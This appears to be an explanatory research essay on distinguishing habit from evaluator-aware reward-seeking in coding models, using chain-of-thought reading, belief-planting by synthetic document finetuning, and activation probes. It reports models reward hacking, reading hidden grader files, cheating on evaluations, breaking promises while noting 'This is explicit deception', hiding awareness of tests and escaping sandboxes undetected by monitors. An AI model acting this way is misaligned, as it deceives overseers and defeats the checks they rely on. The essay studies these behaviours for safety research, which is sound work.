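Developers' own checks also act as an evaluator. If developers discard finished models that fail fuller test suites, the remaining errors are those that both the training tests and the later checks miss, whether or not the models know about these gaps. If developers repeatedly change the training in response to the results, they may also favor models that can recognize when they are being checked. Redwood Research warns that removing obvious reward-seekers in this way could leave models with motives that are harder to detect.

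The coding model as first described trained on one fixed test suite and could not see its scores, so the best starting assumption is that it learned a habit. An evaluator belief becomes much more plausible if developers train the model on many suites, describe the suites in its prompts, or let it see test results and try again. Evaluator search needs similar conditions, plus enough computation to compare alternatives, so it is more likely in written reasoning than inside a single step of the network. Nobody has measured how often each kind of training produces each result, so an investigator should check whether the conclusion still holds when the starting estimate is several times higher or lower.

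## Reading the model's reasoning and watching its actions

Many current models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The easiest way to improve on a starting estimate is to read this reasoning and watch what the model does around the tests. This requires only transcripts, with no further training and no access to the network's internals.

### What would count in the empty-list example

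Suppose the coding model writes reasoning before each function. The table shows what it might write before leaving out the check for an empty list.

| Written reasoning | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Keep it short." | Nothing beyond a habit |
| "This crashes on an empty list, but that rarely comes up." | The model knows about the bug, but may have no belief about the tests |
| "There may be hidden tests, so the output format has to match." | It has a belief about the evaluator, but not about this blind spot |
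| "The tests probably use only non-empty lists, so I can drop the check." | It has a belief about the blind spot and gives it as a reason |
| "Both versions should pass, and the shorter one will score higher." | It is searching by predicted score, perhaps without considering empty lists |

An investigator should compare these statements with the code that follows them. If the model mentions test coverage before 20% of the functions that lack the check and 20% of those that include it, the mentions don't explain the bug. Rates of 40% and 5% would be much more informative. The investigator also needs to know how often the model mentioned test coverage before reinforcement learning, because pretraining alone can lead a model to mention tests.

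The original coding model has no way to inspect its tests, but a coding agent could open the test files, search for a scoring script, or submit versions with and without the check to see which one fails. Some of this is ordinary engineering, since programmers read the tests their code has to pass. The evidence is stronger if the agent looks for files not mentioned in the task and then changes its code to suit what it finds.

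### Metagaming during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked this kind of reasoning in versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, saved during reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. This includes wondering about hidden tests or an unseen monitor, even if the model is wrong about them, but not using a scoring rule stated in the task.

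An automated judge read the model's reasoning and marked the samples that contained metagaming. For particular scenarios, Schoen and Nitishinskaya added narrower measures, such as whether the model speculated about what would earn reward. One scenario tested whether the model would falsely claim success on an impossible coding task. In its reasoning, the model considered whether there were "hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects" and whether they would catch its workaround. An investigator would look for very similar reasoning in the coding model.

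Metagaming became more common on hard engineering tasks and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment evaluation specifically rose from 2% to 20.6% on those evaluations, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked. Training seems to have changed how often the model mentioned being tested more than how well it could tell whether it was.

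In a scenario that tests whether the model will falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise there wasn't just a result of the model writing more. In another scenario, the model was told that it was being evaluated. In one version, a high score would block its deployment, and in the other, a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. If training had just made a stock phrase more common everywhere, the increase should have appeared in both versions, although a habit tied to particular cues could still explain the difference.

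Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period, so rewarded cheating is an unlikely cause of the rise. Thinking about hidden tests can help a model write correct code, for example by reminding it to handle an empty list, and training would then reinforce that thinking. Remarks about graders could also become more common without affecting the code, because every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit.

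The effects of later training, including safety training, varied widely by scenario. The table compares the model at the end of the capability stage with the released o3.

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

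In the log scenario, the model may have become honest for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They suggest that when a model guesses wrongly about what an alignment task rewards, it may be easier for training to adjust the guess than to replace it with a concern for users.

Metagaming was far rarer in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. A co-author later said that some environments had produced almost no reasoning about oversight. A high rate of metagaming on an impossible repair job is therefore weak evidence that a model metagames when it writes a five-line function to average a list.

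### Actions aimed at the evaluator

Højmark and colleagues measured both reasoning and actions in two checkpoints from the same o3 training, on evaluations they designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions that targeted the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of each checkpoint's transcripts contained such an action without stated reasoning about a grader. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed these actions.

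The checkpoints also searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. In one hand-picked example, a model added irrelevant string-parsing code because a hidden file, grader.py, checked for it. A general habit of writing such code explains this poorly, since the model had just read the file containing that detail. These rates come from evaluations designed to elicit the behavior, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary programming.

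Later models have done similar things in tests of ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

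The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

Probing hidden tests is stronger evidence that a model has beliefs about its evaluator than leaving a check out of its code. Learning what the tests contain brings no reward unless a later submission uses that information, and the useful details differ from task to task. Reinforcement could teach an agent to probe routinely. But if the agent adds an empty-list check after finding an empty-list test, and leaves it out after finding none, its code depends on what it learned about the evaluator.

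A model's persistence can also be informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a hacking evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. AISI treats its overall counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

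A model can also act with its evaluator in mind without its actions showing it. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that followed the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. A model that cared only about the user would have acted the same way. A coding model might add the empty-list check because it suspects a hidden test, and its code would still look like good engineering.

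Some newer models reason about training itself as well as the score. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behavior that training could reinforce, and in others it inferred from its own behavior what training had rewarded. A coding model could similarly notice that it tends to skip the empty-list check and conclude that its tests probably never required one. It would then have formed its belief about the evaluator by observing a habit it already had.

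### Why stated reasoning can mislead

A model may write about its evaluator without acting on what it writes. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, the model reasoned about more and more kinds of oversight during training, yet its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. But earlier work on the released o3 found that statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often it misbehaved.

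Reasoning can also justify a choice the model would have made anyway. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. By the end, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers. The original model, given the same reward training, argued this before only 34% of its harmful answers, yet it gave harmful answers about as often. Because the original model behaved similarly while usually not making the argument, the argument probably did not cause the rule-trained model's behavior. A coding model that habitually writes short functions might likewise add that the tests won't check for empty lists only to justify the shortcut.

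An investigator can get some evidence about this without retraining the model, for example by deleting the sentence about the tests, letting the model continue from the edited reasoning, and counting how often its code omits the check. If the rate falls from 45% to 15%, the sentence was influencing the code. If it stays at 45%, the sentence made no difference, although the model might hold the same belief without writing it down.

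Models are often wrong about what an evaluation measures. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, evaluated whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. Callahan (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the model was completely wrong about what the evaluation measured in about 70% of the samples with metagaming. Such a mistaken belief can still guide behavior, but it isn't knowledge of the evaluator's blind spots.

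#### The dispute over the metagaming transcripts

Even accurate transcripts can be interpreted in several ways. One critic of the metagaming work argued that the phrase "outside the scenario" relies on a boundary that exists only in the experimenter's mind. A model receives text, and any capable model will consider where that text came from and what its author wants. In one published transcript, the researchers had asked the model whether a question was part of a process by which developers oversee its behavior, which it could hardly answer without thinking about oversight. The critic added that even reasoning about how to avoid metagaming could count as metagaming.

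One of the authors replied that this transcript was included to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and that the post should have explained this. Other transcripts were clearer, such as those in which a model given an ordinary task reasoned about being monitored, although the task never mentioned monitoring. The author agreed that the concept is loose and could be improved. The post was meant to document how the model's reasoning changed during training, and it explicitly said that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

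The critic's point casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the trend. A stricter definition might lower the rate on the impossible coding task to well below 62.1%, but the choice of definition can't explain a rise across checkpoints that the same judge scored in the same way. The objection also applies less to the coding model, which was asked to average a list. A remark that hidden tests probably skip empty lists goes beyond that request under almost any definition.

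The critic also distinguished reflexes that reward has instilled from flexible pursuit of reward, which is close to the distinction between a habit and an evaluator belief. Some annoying behaviors of coding assistants persist even after a user objects to them, which looks more like a reflex than an attempt to please anyone. The critic accepted that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cited the belief-change experiments on the same o3 run with interest. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how often models adapt in this way in everyday use.

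A coding model's remarks about its tests could be a reflex too. To find out, an investigator could state in the prompt that the tests include an empty list. If the model still writes that the tests won't include one, and still leaves out the code to check for it, the remark is probably just part of the habit.

### What silence can hide

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% estimate that the coding model has an evaluator belief, reads several hundred transcripts, and finds no mention of the tests. Suppose also that a model without the belief would never mention them. If a model with the belief would have a 90% chance of mentioning the tests at least once, the estimate falls to about 4%. If that chance is only 20%, the estimate falls to about 26%. How much the absence of any mention should lower the estimate therefore depends on how much of a model's thinking appears in its text, and evidence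 from late 2026 suggests that less of it now does.

AISI measured the hardest math problems models could solve without writing out any steps. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the model a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes on a different set of tasks. A programmer needs only seconds to guess that a quick test suite skips empty lists. If the math results carry over to programming, even the earlier models could have made that guess without writing it down.

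OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without writing it out to earlier stages of development. Pretrained models that predict text better can do more of this unwritten reasoning, and some changes to the network's architecture also increase it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence for the link with text prediction. Since developers pursue better text prediction for its own sake, unwritten reasoning is likely to grow even if nobody trains for it.

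Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that their control fell quickly with more training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In these tests, the models had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

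Watching actions does not fully make up for missing reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网 reported. It refused 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

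An investigator who counts only statements such as "This is a test" can miss an increase in reasoning about grading. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol said it recognized an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But at matched levels of reasoning effort, it reasoned more often about how it would be graded. Callahan infers that the model had learned not to state its awareness, but the figures don't establish that, and Apollo noted that the model might instead be less aware of being tested.

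A keyword search can also miss reasoning that the model has written out. During o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to graders or monitors outside the scenario, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this. A search of the coding model's transcripts for "test" or "grader" would miss a sentence about what the scoreboard counts.

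When developers train on a model's written reasoning, they can make its silence about a hack less informative. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run of this kind. The share of reward hacks that the written reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, and features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

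Selection can produce this pattern even if the model never decides to hide anything. If an evaluator penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, it misses the shortcuts that the model takes without mentioning them, and training makes those more common.

A drop in observed misbehavior can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it could evade monitors of its written reasoning when told to. METR had already warned, in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, that far fewer signs of misbehavior in a later model could justify more concern, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

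## Changing what the model believes about its evaluator

An investigator can change what a model believes about its tests and see whether its code changes, even when the model's written reasoning reveals little. If the model leaves out the empty-list check because of what it believes about the tests, changing that belief should change the code, even if no test has scored the code in the meantime. A model that leaves out the check from habit should continue to do so.

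### A precedent in animal learning

Psychologists use the same logic, in a procedure called outcome devaluation, to separate habits from goal-directed actions. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

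Experimenters change the food's value away from the lever, then test the animal without giving it any food, so it can't learn from rewards during the test. They also need to rule out simpler causes of reduced pressing, such as a full stomach. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice drink for 45 minutes before each test, once with the flavor they had worked for and once with another flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the other, although they drank about the same amount both times.

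Long training can turn an action into a habit, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. By analogy, an investigator shouldn't assume that the coding model acts out of habit just because it has written 100,000 functions.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of the test for language-model agents. After training, the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The empty-list case differs slightly because new information about the tests changes which code will earn a high score, but not the value of a high score to the model.

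### How contrastive synthetic document finetuning works

Højmark and colleagues used this logic to measure how reward-seeking a model is. The more its behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking it is.

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as established fact. The model learns to predict the text, as it did in pretraining, and nobody scores its code. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim it reads there, or recognize the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

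The process begins with a description of a fictional world. In one world, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary loops. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one, a screencast script, solutions with comprehensions have a 96% pass rate on code-quality checks. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model writing comprehensions, because the model trained on them might simply imitate it.

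*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models absorb a planted claim mainly because the documents agree with one another and reinforce the claim directly, and that how realistic the documents are matters much less.

#### Why planting one preference failed

In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues took models they had trained to please a particular party and used documents about a party's preferences to plant one preference at a time. They expected the models' code to change most when the documents described the party the models were trained to please, but it changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

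The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that a fictional EU regulation required list comprehensions. It inferred that leadership would want to comply, so it used them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. The same problem would arise if a coding model learned that its tests include an empty-list check and added the check for its users' sake.

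One copy of the model is trained on documents saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy is taught the reverse. Each copy reads equal amounts about both styles, roughly 20 million tokens in total, so the copies differ only in which style they were taught the grader and users prefer. If the model follows the grader, the copy taught that the grader prefers comprehensions will use them more often than the other copy.

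Højmark and colleagues did this for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which they included as a control that should matter little to a coding model. They also used two other style choices. One was whether to use single or double quotation marks, and the other was whether code should catch an error and return a fallback value or stop. The error-handling choice is the closest to the empty-list check, because a function that catches the error from dividing by zero can return a value for an empty list.

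#### From two rates to a log-odds gap

The simplest measure is the difference between the two copies in how often a feature appears. But a feature that already appears 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the model responds. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds, the logarithm of a feature's probability divided by the probability of its absence:

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))

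p is the feature's rate when the grader favors it and the other authority opposes it, and q is its rate when these preferences are reversed. The calculation first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that rates of 0% and 100% don't produce infinite values.

Suppose a feature starts with log-odds b. Believing that the grader favors the feature adds g, and believing that the grader opposes it subtracts g. Beliefs about the other authority's preference add or subtract d in the same way. The log-odds are then b + g − d in one copy and b − g + d in the other, so the gap between the copies is Δ = 2(g − d). The starting tendency b cancels out, as does any effect that the documents have on both copies alike. The gap measures only the grader's influence relative to the other authority's, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or that it gives them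 equal weight.

### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models for which they knew the right answer. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, tasks in which the grader, users and leadership wanted different things, and told it which to satisfy. They kept the attempts that succeeded and had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own goal. They then trained a separate copy of the model on the examples for each authority.

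On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three copies. With the grader-pleasing copy, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tilt towards the grader. Although the method detected that training moved the gap towards users on all four sets, an investigator who saw only the finished copy would have reached the wrong conclusion on three of them.

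These copies learned from examples that explicitly stated a wish to please someone, so they may be much easier to diagnose than a model that learned a similar tendency from reward alone. Two models that Redwood Research trained by reinforcement learning are a harder test, since both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader's preference on comprehensions was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, another model with public weights, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately observed that gpt-oss-120b adopted hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

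Training to hack seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to information about graders in general. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the model adopts a grader's preferred way of building lists after reading about that preference. The original model's 33-point gap shows that it was already somewhat responsive before this training.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's capability training, the run in which metagaming became more common. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three authorities, averaged across the tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The estimated probability that it grew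 was nearly 100% for each of the three. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

The rise varied by task. On short Python tasks and a set of tasks involving promises, the estimated probability that the grader had risen relative to each other authority was at least 99%. On exercises from a public coding benchmark, it was 60% to 81%. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had risen relative to users was 17%.

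Højmark and colleagues argue that the change is specific to the grader because the gaps between other authorities stayed small. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a general increase in responsiveness could also leave those gaps small. Suppose later checkpoints act on all planted beliefs twice as strongly. If users and leadership began with equal influence, the gap between them would stay at zero, while the grader's existing lead would double. Comparisons with EU law are more informative because it should start with less influence than users or leadership, so a general increase would widen those gaps. The estimated probabilities that users and leadership gained influence relative to EU law were 98% and 84%, respectively, although the changes were small. A general increase in responsiveness may therefore explain part of the trend.

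#### Broken promises

To test whether the same sensitivity affects honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote new documents about situations in which a rule gets in the way of finishing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the main test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding task, but a supervisor will grant the rights it needs only if it promises never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

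| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 | about 68 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are log(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and log(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a difference of about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of about 0.75.

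In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and fail an honest refusal, wrote "This is explicit deception", and went ahead with it. A second evaluation, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. A habit of finishing tasks regardless of promises would not produce such a large gap when only the planted beliefs change.

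The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as the copy that learned the grader rewards finishing, which complicates the interpretation. Perhaps the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so only the opposite information changed its behavior.

Højmark and colleagues suspect instead that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent. In the simple model above, the midpoint between the two copies' log-odds, 1.90 and −2.31, is about −0.2, or a rate of 45%. If the rate before training was about 87%, the documents' emphasis on honesty lowered the log-odds by about 2.1 in both copies, and the belief about the grader then added 2.1 in one copy and subtracted 2.1 in the other. This explanation fits the early checkpoint better, because both of its copies broke the promise much less often than before. Training another copy on similar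 documents about honesty that never mention a grader would help separate the two explanations.

### Other explanations for the gap

A planted belief can affect a model's code only if the model draws on it while writing. All the checkpoints could name the grader's preference when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it in their reasoning on coding tasks. On ten sets of tasks with alignment dilemmas, even when the checkpoints reasoned at greatest length, the early one mentioned the planted facts only about 1% of the time and the late one 11%. So the gap may have grown partly because the late checkpoint recalled those facts more often.

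To address this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning recalled the planted preferences correctly. The grader's advantage over each other authority still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% in each comparison. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on those ten sets of tasks. It also favored samples in which the model was already thinking about the grader, because the models almost never mentioned the other authorities.

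Recall is hard to separate from the tendency under study. One copy of the model, trained to please leadership, was also trained on documents stating that EU law prefers comprehensions and leadership prefers loops. It correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues repeated the training with only the EU documents, that figure rose to 100%. In a further run of the original test, the model recalled both preferences correctly in 18% of answers but still gave leadership's preference. A model may therefore seem to forget an authority's preference because it gives that authority little weight, and correcting for poor recall could remove part of the effect an investigator wants to measure.

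#### Differences between the documents

Documents about a grader's taste in code might be more believable than documents about a chief executive's. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents' length, structure and tone, but they can't rule out every difference in believability. A constant difference would distort the gap at each checkpoint but wouldn't explain why the gap grows. When they asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint rated the documents about all four authorities slightly lower, with no sign of a growing advantage for those about the grader.

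Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than users are. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but have not run that experiment.

#### Side effects of the training

The documents can also change more than the intended belief. They reduced how often the copies trained to please a known authority did so, from 67% to 72% of the test scenarios down to 37% to 46%. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that ordinary synthetic document finetuning also makes models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Side effects that are the same in both copies don't affect the gap between them, but the gap is still measured on altered copies, and the investigator wants to know about the original model.

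#### Models that recognize the test

A model that realizes someone has planted a belief in it may hide how it would normally respond. Højmark and colleagues used AI graders to scan about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected this, then reviewed the strongest candidates by hand. They found one case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. This is reassuring about current models, but the search could find only doubts that the models wrote down.

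Højmark and colleagues had more trouble when they stated the same preferences in the prompt. For GPT-5.5, the grader's advantage was 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons, but adding a short tag that hinted at a hidden test turned these into disadvantages of 9 and 5 points. For the o3 checkpoints, the prompt version showed sensitivity to the grader but no consistent increase over training. They think the later checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted the results.

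This reasoning is partly circular. The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise, and they trust the document method over the prompt method partly because it shows that rise. The prompt method had also passed its own check, correctly identifying the favored authority when a model was prompted to favor one, so passing such a check doesn't guarantee that a method can rank checkpoints. The reward-hacking models are better evidence for the document method, because another organization trained them and there was an independent reason to expect a larger gap.

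The evidence for a rise during ordinary training still comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. A null result on another model would be hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

### A believed preference is not a known blind spot

Even if the gap measured reward-seeking perfectly, it would show only how a model responds to what it believes its grader prefers. The documents supply that belief, so the model doesn't have to discover anything about its real evaluator. Most of the planted preferences also aren't errors. For example, a grader that likes double quotation marks isn't overrating bad code.

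The coding model could follow every preference an investigator planted and still leave out the empty-list check purely from habit. The experiment would show that the model would use information about its tests if it had any, but not whether it has any. The gap also can't distinguish an evaluator belief from evaluator search, because either would make the code change.

#### A model built to know its evaluator's errors

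Researchers have built a model that knows about its evaluator's errors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created it for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which teams tried to discover what the model was secretly pursuing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

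Researchers first trained Llama on documents describing 52 fictional biases in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and Python code whose variable names ignore the language's usual style. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases, except for five that they held out. Afterward, the model exploited the held-out biases more often too. Since the second stage was designed not to reward those five behaviors, the best explanation is that the model had learned a general tendency to exploit whatever reward-model biases it had read about.

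Training the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones produced this generalization, but training it only to imitate high-scoring answers reduced its use of the held-out biases. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some of the imitated answers lacked these biases where they could have been used, which would have taught the model not to use them.

They also put news articles describing new biases in the prompt. The articles attributed the biases either to reward models or to others, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to act on a bias if it was attributed to a reward model. In a similar model based on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

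This is a useful positive control, a case where the investigator knows that the thing being tested for is present. It shows that a model can learn about its evaluator's errors from text and act on them in ways that training never specifically rewarded. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, it doesn't tell us whether ordinary training against an imperfect evaluator teaches a model about those errors.

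### A proposed experiment on blind spots

An investigator could adapt the two-copy method to study blind spots directly. The two experiments described here are proposals, and none of the studies above included them.

The simpler experiment repeats the earlier comparison of test descriptions, but puts the descriptions in training documents instead of the prompt. One copy of the model is trained on documents saying that its tests never use an empty list, and another on documents saying that the tests run every function on one. Both sets also say that users want empty lists handled, which limits belief transfer, and neither mentions the check or shows any code. If the copy that expects empty-list tests writes the check more often, the model has inferred how the coverage affects its score. That would go beyond following a stated preference, but the model would still have learned about the gap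 from the documents.

The documents must not reveal the gap if the investigator wants to test whether the model learned about it during training. The investigator could train two coding models, one against tests that omit empty lists and one against tests that omit negative numbers, and then make two copies of each. One copy would learn from the documents that the tests from its original training will decide its score. The other would learn that a sample of users' inputs will decide it, with empty lists and negative numbers equally common. The documents wouldn't say which of these two kinds of input the original tests cover.

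Each copy then chooses between two finished programs of equal length. One fails only on empty lists, and the other only on negative numbers. A model may find one bug more familiar because it has written it many times, but this should affect both of its copies equally. The table shows how the choice should change when the original tests, rather than users' inputs, decide the score.

| What guides the choice | Model whose tests omitted empty lists | Model whose tests omitted negative numbers |
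|---|---|---|
| Habit | No change | No change |
| A general guess that quick tests skip empty lists | Chooses the empty-list bug more often | Chooses the empty-list bug more often |
| Knowledge of what its own tests omit | Chooses the empty-list bug more often | Chooses the negative-number bug more often |

Suppose the model whose tests omitted empty lists chose the program with the empty-list bug 80% of the time when the original tests decided the score and 55% of the time when users' inputs did. Its log-odds gap would be about 1.2. If the other model's rates were 25% and 52%, its gap would be about −1.2. A habit or a general guess about tests would not easily explain gaps in opposite directions. The investigator would then have to check whether the same knowledge affects the code the models write, since a model might use it only to choose between programs.

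Training a separate copy of the model for every version of the documents takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger's possible shortcut is to train one model on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. The model then tends to treat any new fact in that tag as true. On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter model accepted new facts without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% before this training. But it more often attributed facts to the prompt when they were about events after its training data ended. It might do the same with a description of an unfamiliar test suite.

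The hardest part may be getting the model to connect the phrase "original tests" with an evaluator it has never seen. If it doesn't make that connection, its choices won't change even if training did teach it what the tests omit. The experiment therefore needs a positive control like the model Marks and colleagues built, here a coding model already trained on documents describing the gap in its own tests. If that model's choices don't change either, the experiment can't detect this kind of knowledge, and a null result from the other models isn't evidence that they lack it.

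## Looking for the evaluator inside the network

An investigator who has the coding model's weights can look for what it already knows about its tests, without planting a belief first. Each time the model writes a token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out what comes next. If knowledge of the missing test is affecting the function, the activations should encode that knowledge while the model is writing.

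### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe reads a concept from activations. To build a simple one, an investigator collects pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The tests include an empty list" and "The tests use only non-empty lists." The network processes both, and the investigator records its activations, h₊ for the first sentence and h₋ for the second. The average of h₊ − h₋ over all the pairs is a direction, d. To score new text, the investigator multiplies each activation by the matching number in d and adds the products. A high score means the activations resemble those for the first kind of sentence. Other probes, like those in the Sokoban study, are classifiers trained on many labeled activations.

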